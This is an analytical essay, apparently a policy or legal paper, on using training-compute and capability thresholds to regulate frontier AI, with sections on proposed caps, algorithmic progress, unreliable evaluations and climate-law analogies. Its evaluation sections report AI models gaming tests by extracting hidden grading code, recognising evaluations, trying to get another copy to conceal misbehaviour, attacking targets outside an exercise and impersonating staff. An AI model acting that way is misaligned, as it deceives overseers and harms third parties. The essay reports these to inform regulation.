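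This number restricts the government more than it restricts developers. A model that seemed likely to kill 40 people and injure nobody else would fall below the minimum. The explosion at the Turkish rubbish tip killed 39, so an AI disaster on that scale would count only if it also seriously injured at least twelve people. California's SB 53 uses the same two figures, 50 people and $1 billion, to define the catastrophic risks that developers' safety plans must cover. In Anthropic's draft, they would determine when the State may intervene at all. The draft gives no probability, so a court would have to decide how likely the harm had to be.

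Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. His first point seems right about the power to block a model, since the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised after these criticisms to revise the text.

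The second proposal came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. It has five main rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

- developers would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as those of releasing it;
- government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests;
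- outside evaluators would have access similar to that of employees;
- a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models;
- the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The last rule is a conditional capability limit, but the outline does not set the limits. The only number, 60 to 90 days, limits how fast development can go, and a developer that waits long enough may continue. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version itself. It has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend).

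Amodei's outline goes further than his company's October draft because it would let the authorities block training itself. It still would not satisfy those who want a general halt. He wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Several developers already have capability thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of several dangers. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI wrote this definition, which contains no score, and it tests its own models and decides whether they meet it.

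GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use the full cyber capabilities.

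The framework's April 2025 version had called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The threshold therefore made development conditional on safeguards, which OpenAI also judged, rather than prohibiting it absolutely.

A government test suggests how much depends on safeguards. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute gave an early version of Astra a simulated hacking task with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test removed an important protection, these figures are not an estimate of what the released version would do.

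OpenAI changed its behaviour because of the threshold, which is evidence that a capability limit stated in words can work. But a company can rewrite its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

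These private thresholds now have some legal force. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain which thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks the companies that sign it to define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. In both cases the developer still chooses the threshold. A State that relied entirely on this arrangement would struggle to claim that it had regulated the danger itself, although it could argue that outside scrutiny partly made up for this weakness.

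### Four proposed caps

The proposals for actual caps come from researchers and campaigners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international control of AI hardware, four of which give a compute figure. It lists caps separately from thresholds that trigger licensing or monitoring.

The lowest cap is in a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would make very large training runs illegal and technically difficult. The two highest caps are in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep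 the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

For scale, the last column uses Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed | Grok 4 compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | No speed cap, but monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | 500 times the cap |
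| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | 50 times the cap |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second, with a licence above 10^17 | Half the cap |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second, with regulation above 10^18 | Half the cap |

The second row is somewhat uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a strict cap, and Koopmanschap co-wrote the proposal. But the proposal mentions 10^25 only as an example of an "initial ceiling" above which developers would face more scrutiny. Its general aim is to prevent training above some limit, so it is best read as an argument for a cap with a provisional figure.

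A speed limit can support a limit on the total, because slow hardware needs longer to reach it. Hardware that performs 10^20 FLOP per second reaches 10^27 FLOP in

10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

That speed is roughly the combined peak of 100,000 H100 chips. At the 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path*, the same training would take more than three years. Running at a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed would lengthen the two periods to about 290 days and nearly eight years, giving inspectors much more time to notice the training.

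Aguirre's speed limit restricts how much computation a trained model can use each second to produce its answers. Even a model trained below the cap on training compute could do a great deal of reasoning in a short time if it ran extremely fast.

*Keep the Future Human* also counts compute more broadly than most laws do. Under its *Appendixes*, the total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the total also includes the larger model's training. It excludes trial models that are discarded. Two laws with the same cap of 10^27 FLOP could therefore allow different models if they counted compute differently.

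### How the authors choose their figures

Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with current methods and want a margin in case methods improve. They do not claim to know how much compute would produce a superintelligence. Several strong models of 2025 had already used more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training at the cap would cost only around a million dollars, so the ban would affect far more companies than a limit at the frontier.

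The treaty proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. That treaty set warship limits below what the great powers already had, so they had to scrap dozens of large ships. The AI treaty would be milder in one respect, because people could keep using existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download some of them.

Those older models are the reason for the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training after a model's main training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall a model that people have copied onto their own machines, but they think governments can still prevent large improvements to it, because these require a lot of computing power. Under their draft, any further training of a model from before the treaty counts as post-training.

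A developer would have to submit its code and data in advance for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident.

The treaty's technical body could permit training runs above the cap for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless a member of the treaty's executive council vetoed the decision.

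In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre explains that he chose 10^27 FLOP because it was higher than the compute of any system then trained, and that he would revise it as people learned more about how capability grows with compute. He wants the cap mainly as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. He admits that a compute limit is a blunt tool and probably would not prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious harm unless the limit was quite low. He relies on licensing, safety cases and strict liability to control those systems.

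Aguirre's observation about existing models dates from early 2025 and may no longer hold. Grok 4 used half the compute that the cap allows. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, which means it doubles about every six months. Aguirre set the cap above the amount of compute in use at the time, but it could have come to forbid the newest models before any government had considered it.

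*A Narrow Path* aims to hold off the danger of extinction for at least 20 years through cooperation between countries. That explains why Miotti and colleagues want a durable limit backed by international institutions, but many figures could serve the same aim. Miotti had earlier helped write *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose central provision would ban developing AI systems above a compute limit. *A Narrow Path* sets a more permissive cap than the MIRI draft does, but its speed limit is ten times stricter than Aguirre's.

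### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

Much of the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 comes from how much each proposal relies on the cap alone. Aguirre can set a high cap because his plan has other rules for dangerous systems below it. Scher and colleagues also restrict research and monitor smaller runs, but they don't think a regulator could reliably certify a more advanced model as safe, so they want the cap to keep new models below the 2025 frontier.

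The proposals also allow differently for progress in training methods. According to an estimate that MIRI cites in a later explanation of its figures, developers need about three times less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. MIRI imagined its treaty starting one or two years after it wrote the draft. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously required 9 × 10^24. The whole thousandfold gap corresponds to a little over six years of such progress, since

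3^6.3 ≈ 1,000.

On this estimate, Aguirre's cap would have to fall by a factor of three every year to keep the permitted capability constant. He recognises the problem and would let an international agency lower the limit. MIRI says newer evidence points to even faster progress, which is one reason its treaty would also ban research into better training methods.

These technical differences stem from a disagreement about how to act when nobody knows where the danger begins. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. The comparison persuades only people who already think that there is a cliff and that braking does much less harm than falling off it. MIRI acknowledges that too low a threshold would sacrifice a great deal of value. It also calls its own figure a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough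 for superintelligence.

One reader replied that this cap was far below the thresholds in Europe and California and might seem politically impossible. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis, and MIRI replied that it had tried to supply more of that analysis. Heim and Koessler argued that stricter requirements need higher thresholds because compute is a crude measure, but MIRI would forbid training at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. MIRI argues that nobody can undo the creation of a superintelligence, so a regulator should accept many false alarms.

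That position is coherent but of limited use to a court. In the Dutch climate case, governments had already endorsed a range, and the judges chose the most permissive figure in it. The proposed AI caps span three orders of magnitude, and no government has adopted any of them. A judge who made the same choice among these caps would arrive at 10^27 FLOP, which MIRI considers far too dangerous.

### Capability limits and red lines

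Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit compute instead, because developers can estimate it before training. Their treaty still has to define superintelligence, and it does so with a verbal description that an inspector could hardly test for: an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

The draft treaty legally presumes that a developer that exceeds the compute limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so the authorities have to prove only how much compute it used. This is a sensible way to tie a verbal prohibition to a measurable number, although it would treat a developer with harmless intentions the same as a reckless one.

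Aguirre combines compute and capability differently. He sorts AI systems into five risk tiers according to whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car acts autonomously but has a narrow task, so it belongs in a lower tier than a system that is strong in all three. Developers would need a national authority to approve their safety plan before training such a system. Systems in the top tier also exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use, and Aguirre would prohibit them until governments agreed to lift this cap on compute.

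Only that top tier contains a figure. For the two tiers below it, a developer would have to show before deployment that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. A regulator would eventually have to set that level as a number, like aviation's one in a billion, and Aguirre leaves that choice open.

Campaigners and scientists often call for **red lines**, which are things that no AI system should do or be able to do. An early list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Their statement from Beijing in March 2024 covered AI systems that:

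- copy or improve themselves without human approval;
- seek undue power;
- substantially help people to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of these.

The list contains no numbers. A treaty could easily add them to some items, for example by defining a serious financial loss as $1 billion, but others, such as undue power, have no obvious unit of measurement.

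In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It suggested prohibiting some uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to decide where to draw the lines. Türk's appeal to the Human Rights Council a year later was similarly general.

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make one red line American law by permanently banning superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". The ban would address the danger much more directly than a reporting threshold. As a test, however, Casar's description has the weakness that Hernandez identified in outcome-based bans, because a regulator may learn that a system is beyond control only by failing to control it.

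Bans without numeric limits can work when they cover what people do with AI. The EU's AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. An authority can look at how a company uses its system and decide whether that use is banned. A ban on what a system is able to do is harder to enforce, because the ability may not appear until someone looks for it in the right way.

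None of these proposals bans a model for exceeding a particular test score. Part of the reason, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, is that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect failures nobody has thought of, so a low score would not show that a model was safe.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use test scores to adjust the compute threshold. Experts would give new models a broad set of tests and check whether any had used less compute to match an earlier model's performance. If a developer reached the same performance with a third of the compute, a limit of 10^25 FLOP might fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they do not specify which tests to use.

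## What a compute or capability number measures and what it misses

A fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP permits more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. They improve model design, training procedures and training data. Researchers call the combined effect **algorithmic progress**, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of it.

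### The erosion of a fixed cap

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t.

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today, using three published rates. The costs start from Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and assume that chip rental prices don't fall. The last column assumes 16 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would monitor only larger groups of chips.

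| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years | Cost of the chips | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP | $260,000 | 22 months |
| 6 times | 10^25 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP | $32,000 | 12 weeks |
| 16 times | 10^25 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP | $1,700 | 4 to 5 days |

A developer that obeyed the cap would benefit too. At the middle rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would match a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP today, which is twice the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

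The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

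Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the rate of 6. They combined 38 tests into a single capability scale and fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k they used three families of Llama models, because the members of a family share their methods and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay the same while b rises by that much, ln(compute) must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, so the compute needed shrinks each year by a factor of

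e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The answer is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Across the families, the factor ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The rate of 16 is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of performance, the paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that each reached that level with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 in a weighted average. The paper forecasts a factor of roughly 20 over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

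Each of those lines depends on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. A reader of the full post thought the lower figures were reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach benchmark scores, but overstated algorithmic progress. Developers can tune models for well-known tests without making them equally better at other work.

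Epoch AI's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. A cap would take more than three years to become ten times too loose at a rate of 2, but only ten months at a rate of 16.

A cap that stopped training runs from growing might erode more slowly than this suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Ho and others had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

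They attribute most of the gains at large scale to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The more important one was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also concludes that some advances bring their full benefit only at large scale.

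Part of the apparent yearly progress in methods may therefore come from yearly growth in compute, which a cap would stop. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about real models extrapolate from there to 10^23. Better data may also keep improving models even if training runs stay the same size. A legislator can be fairly sure that a fixed cap will become less effective over time, but cannot reliably predict how fast.

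### Computation that the total leaves out

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. **Inference compute** is the computation a model does when somebody uses it, and it does not count toward the training total.

It can be tiny by comparison. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. If the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses all its parameters, a million tokens of reasoning take

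2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^6 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP.

A thousand such attempts at one problem would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/25,000 of the compute used to train the model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 or Britain's voluntary approach covers inference. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that can reason at length or try repeatedly. Nobody has measured this hundredfold reduction, which Ansari offers as an illustration, and extra attempts help most when someone can tell which answer is right. Aguirre's speed limit is unusual among the proposed caps because it restricts inference.

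Inference is harder to regulate than training. A large training run is one long job for one identifiable customer, while a popular model answers a huge number of short requests, and inspecting them would intrude on users' privacy. A limit on FLOP per second would also miss part of the growth in inference capacity, which depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

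Compute counts can also miss **distillation**, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and needed about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Aguirre would add the teacher's, which closes the gap in principle, but a developer that trains on another company's model may not know how much compute that model took.

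Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has. Epoch AI points out that distillation does not let a developer go beyond the best existing models with the same compute. A cap that prevented anyone from training dangerous larger models would therefore limit what anyone could distil. It would give much less protection if such a model already existed, or if a country outside the agreement trained one.

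A limit on training compute can also miss gains from fine-tuning. According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, a single post-training improvement often improves performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 3 × 10^26. California counts fine-tuning compute towards its threshold, but this barely changes the total when the fine-tuning uses little. Scher and colleagues' separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training addresses the problem more directly, but it would still allow any improvement that used less compute.

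### A better model from less compute

GPT-5 is the best-known case of compute and capability moving in opposite directions. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65, a difference about as large as the best models' improvement in a year. A cap set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5.

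Compute is still a guide to capability, despite one such pair. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. Within a family of models that share their methods, capability rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute. The relation is looser between models from different companies and years, but a cap has to treat them all alike.

Outsiders often do not know how much compute was used to train a model. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The total has presumably grown, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

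When developers had published too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimated it from the model's test scores. For models whose real compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the European threshold. A regulator would learn little about risk from such an estimate, because it is a test score converted into FLOP. Regulators could rely instead on what developers report, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check those reports.

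### One model, several scores

A limit on capability would avoid these problems if somebody could measure capability reliably. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to do so for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's **time horizon**, which is the length of software task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of a task is the number of hours it would take a skilled person.

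The model often cheated by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the instructions ruled out. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
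|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied.

If a law banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be lawful under METR's usual rule and unlawful under the other two. Even under the usual rule, its legality would be uncertain because the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. That rule also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so the law might allow a less trustworthy model and ban an honest one with the same skill.

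OpenAI also had a legal right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight. A State that based a ban on test scores would need testers who could publish without the developer's permission.

Results can vary just as widely when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize, requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. With a harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, the score was 99.9 percent. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared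 with $26,000.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the better harness with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Both of Astra's scores are genuine. The score from the standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the score from the better harness is closer to what the model can do with good tools. A capability limit should use the second kind of score, since someone planning an attack would use good tools too. But users can keep improving the harness after the test, so a model that scored below the limit in the laboratory may exceed it a month later without further training.

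### Tests that wear out and models that notice them

Ho and colleagues describe the relation between ability and score with a formula that also explains why tests wear out:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is a constant for that test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, raising C by two points from there lifts the score to 88 percent. For a model already four points above the difficulty, the same gain lifts the score only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. By then the test is **saturated** and can hardly distinguish a good model from a far better one. Most tests reach that stage within a few years, and some within months.

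An index that combines many tests stays useful for longer than a single test, because harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. But the index averages over different skills. In Ho and colleagues' data, several Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. A legislator worried about biological weapons would learn little from an average of tests that mostly cover mathematics, reasoning and programming.

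A high rank on a capability index also does not guarantee competence at ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR did not report that the model had deliberately scored low, but a model that recognises a test could in principle hide an ability. A high score earned without cheating proves that the model can do the task, so it is stronger evidence than a low score, which may only mean that the testers failed to bring the ability out.

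Developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, so a developer might break a ban on building models above a capability limit and find out only afterward. The limit works better as a condition for release, but then it doesn't address theft of the model or accidents inside the company.

Testing can itself cause harm, as the escapes of 2026 showed. Another occurred that October, when AI agents in a third party's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

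### Which defects revision can cure

An inexact proxy can still be useful. Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a light first filter holds despite most of these errors, because a developer whose model is flagged by mistake only has to do a round of testing, whereas under a cap the developer would have to give up the model.

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute cap looser over time, but a regulator can correct for this by lowering the cap. The expert reviews that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would do this, though how well they work depends heavily on how often the experts meet. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a cap reviewed yearly becomes six times too loose before each correction, while one reviewed quarterly becomes at most about 1.6 times too loose.

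Parliament could write automatic cuts into the law instead, but it would have to guess the rate correctly. If the law assumed 3 and the true rate was 6, the cap would be

(6 ÷ 3)^3 = 8 times

too high after three years. If the true rate was 16, it would be about 150 times too high. Regular measurement therefore seems better than a schedule, even though the measurements come from the same imperfect tests.

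Epoch AI points out that a regulator would also face pressure to raise the number as more models passed it. According to Ansari's study of hardware, Erben and others have proposed raising the European figure to 10^26 FLOP. That could make sense for a trigger, since it would let officials concentrate on the most advanced models. But a cap meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to fall as methods improve, so a law could not use one figure for both purposes for long.

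There is also a practical limit to how far a cap can be lowered. After three years at the middle rate, the cap would have to fall to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs $32,000 on the assumptions used above. Many universities and small companies could afford to exceed that, and a further year would bring the cost down to about $5,000. So even a well-run cap probably only delays access to a dangerous ability, though the delay could still be valuable if governments used it to build defences.

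Saturation can be fixed in much the same way, by replacing the test. The law could also specify the harness and how to treat cheating, so that different laboratories would be more likely to get the same result. That result could still be inaccurate, because the harness they all use might underestimate what the model can do.

Changing the number in the law would not fix other defects. A lower compute cap would still not count inference, and it would still allow a stronger model that used less compute than a weaker one, as GPT-5 did. With a stricter limit on test scores, a model could still recognise the test, and the tests would still miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. These are objections to treating any compute total or test score as a measure of risk. Unknown dangers are also a problem for prohibitions written in words, because somebody still has to find out what a system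 can do.

Combining compute with tests helps because they go wrong in different ways, much like the two capital ratios for banks. But if the law forbids only models that exceed both a compute figure and a test score, a dangerous model trained with little compute remains lawful. Forbidding models that exceed either one would catch that model, along with many harmless ones.

It may work better to use compute and capability thresholds in sequence. Authorities could use the compute figure to decide who must notify them and submit to tests, then use the test results to decide whether training may continue and what the developer may release. Ansari defends compute thresholds as a first screen that is useful but insufficient on its own. The authorities would also need to be able to call in a small model that looked dangerous, as the European Commission already can.

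In that arrangement, exceeding the compute figure does not make anything illegal. Officials decide what a developer may do after weighing several imperfect tests, so the system resembles the safety cases of Britain's offshore oil industry more than it resembles a cap.

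## Few sources or many: the comparison with diffuse pollution

Someone who accepts that compute is a poor measure of a model's danger can still argue for a numeric limit by comparing AI with climate change. Many people and companies emit greenhouse gases, and none emits enough to decide the outcome. A government therefore cannot show that it has done its part unless someone has worked out how large that part is. Abel (2025), in *The European Court of Human Rights and Climate Change*, expects the Swiss judgment to have roughly this effect, because States that must quantify their remaining emissions will have to be clearer about their share of the global effort. If the danger from AI also came from many small contributors, States might need to define their shares of that danger too.

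Regulators call scattered contributors of this kind **diffuse sources**, such as the cars in a city or the fields along a river. **Point sources** are few and identifiable, such as factory chimneys or sewage pipes. The comparison with climate change works only if AI counts as a diffuse source.

### The Strasbourg Court's contrast

Most environmental cases at the European Court of Human Rights before *KlimaSeniorinnen* concerned a nuisance from an identifiable source. Kapelańska-Pręgowska (2025), in *Comments on the ECtHR Decision in Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz*, lists waste treatment plants, a gold mine, a coal mine, airports and motorways. The Court explained in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that the parties in such cases know where the pollution comes from and roughly who lives close enough to suffer from it. It added that experts can usually connect the pollution to the harm, and that the State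 can order a remedy at the source.

Greenhouse gases differ on almost every point. The table sets out the Court's contrast and adds the training of frontier AI models, which was not at issue in the case.

| Feature | Local pollution | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | One site or a few | Countless | A small but growing group of companies |
| Activity | Often a distinct, hazardous one | Basic activities such as heating, transport and farming | A distinct one that few people take part in |
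| Path to the harm | Fairly direct | A long chain through the climate and the weather | Long, and disputed for the worst harms |
| People exposed | Those nearby | Whole populations | Whole populations |
| Where a State can act | At the source | Across the whole economy | At the developer or the data centre |

The Court concluded that it could not simply transfer its older case law to climate change. Applying the climate rulings to AI requires the same care. Frontier training has few sources, like local pollution, but could harm people everywhere, like climate change. The demand for a carbon budget arose mainly because emissions have many sources, so States had to divide up a reduction that none of them could achieve alone. A danger to everybody is graver than a danger to one village, but its wider reach does not create a total for States to divide.

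The same contrast could also help a claimant suing a foreign State. Abel explains that the young Portuguese applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* lost against other countries partly because emissions come from basic human activities that the Court could not label dangerous, so a State's liability for harm abroad would have had no limit. That worry is much weaker for frontier training, an unusual activity carried out by a few companies. But the territorial limit on jurisdiction would still be an obstacle.

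### Causation without "but for"

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Hardly anyone could pass that test against a single country over climate change. The European Court of Human Rights therefore divided the problem into four links:

1. from emissions to climate change;
2. from climate change to risks for people's rights;
3. from a State's failure to act to the harm, or risk of harm, that particular people face;
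4. from the conduct of one State, among many, to the effects people complain of.

No government in the case disputed the science. The Court rejected a strict "but for" test for a State's responsibility for its own failures. A State can be responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". It cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to other countries, since each has its own share.

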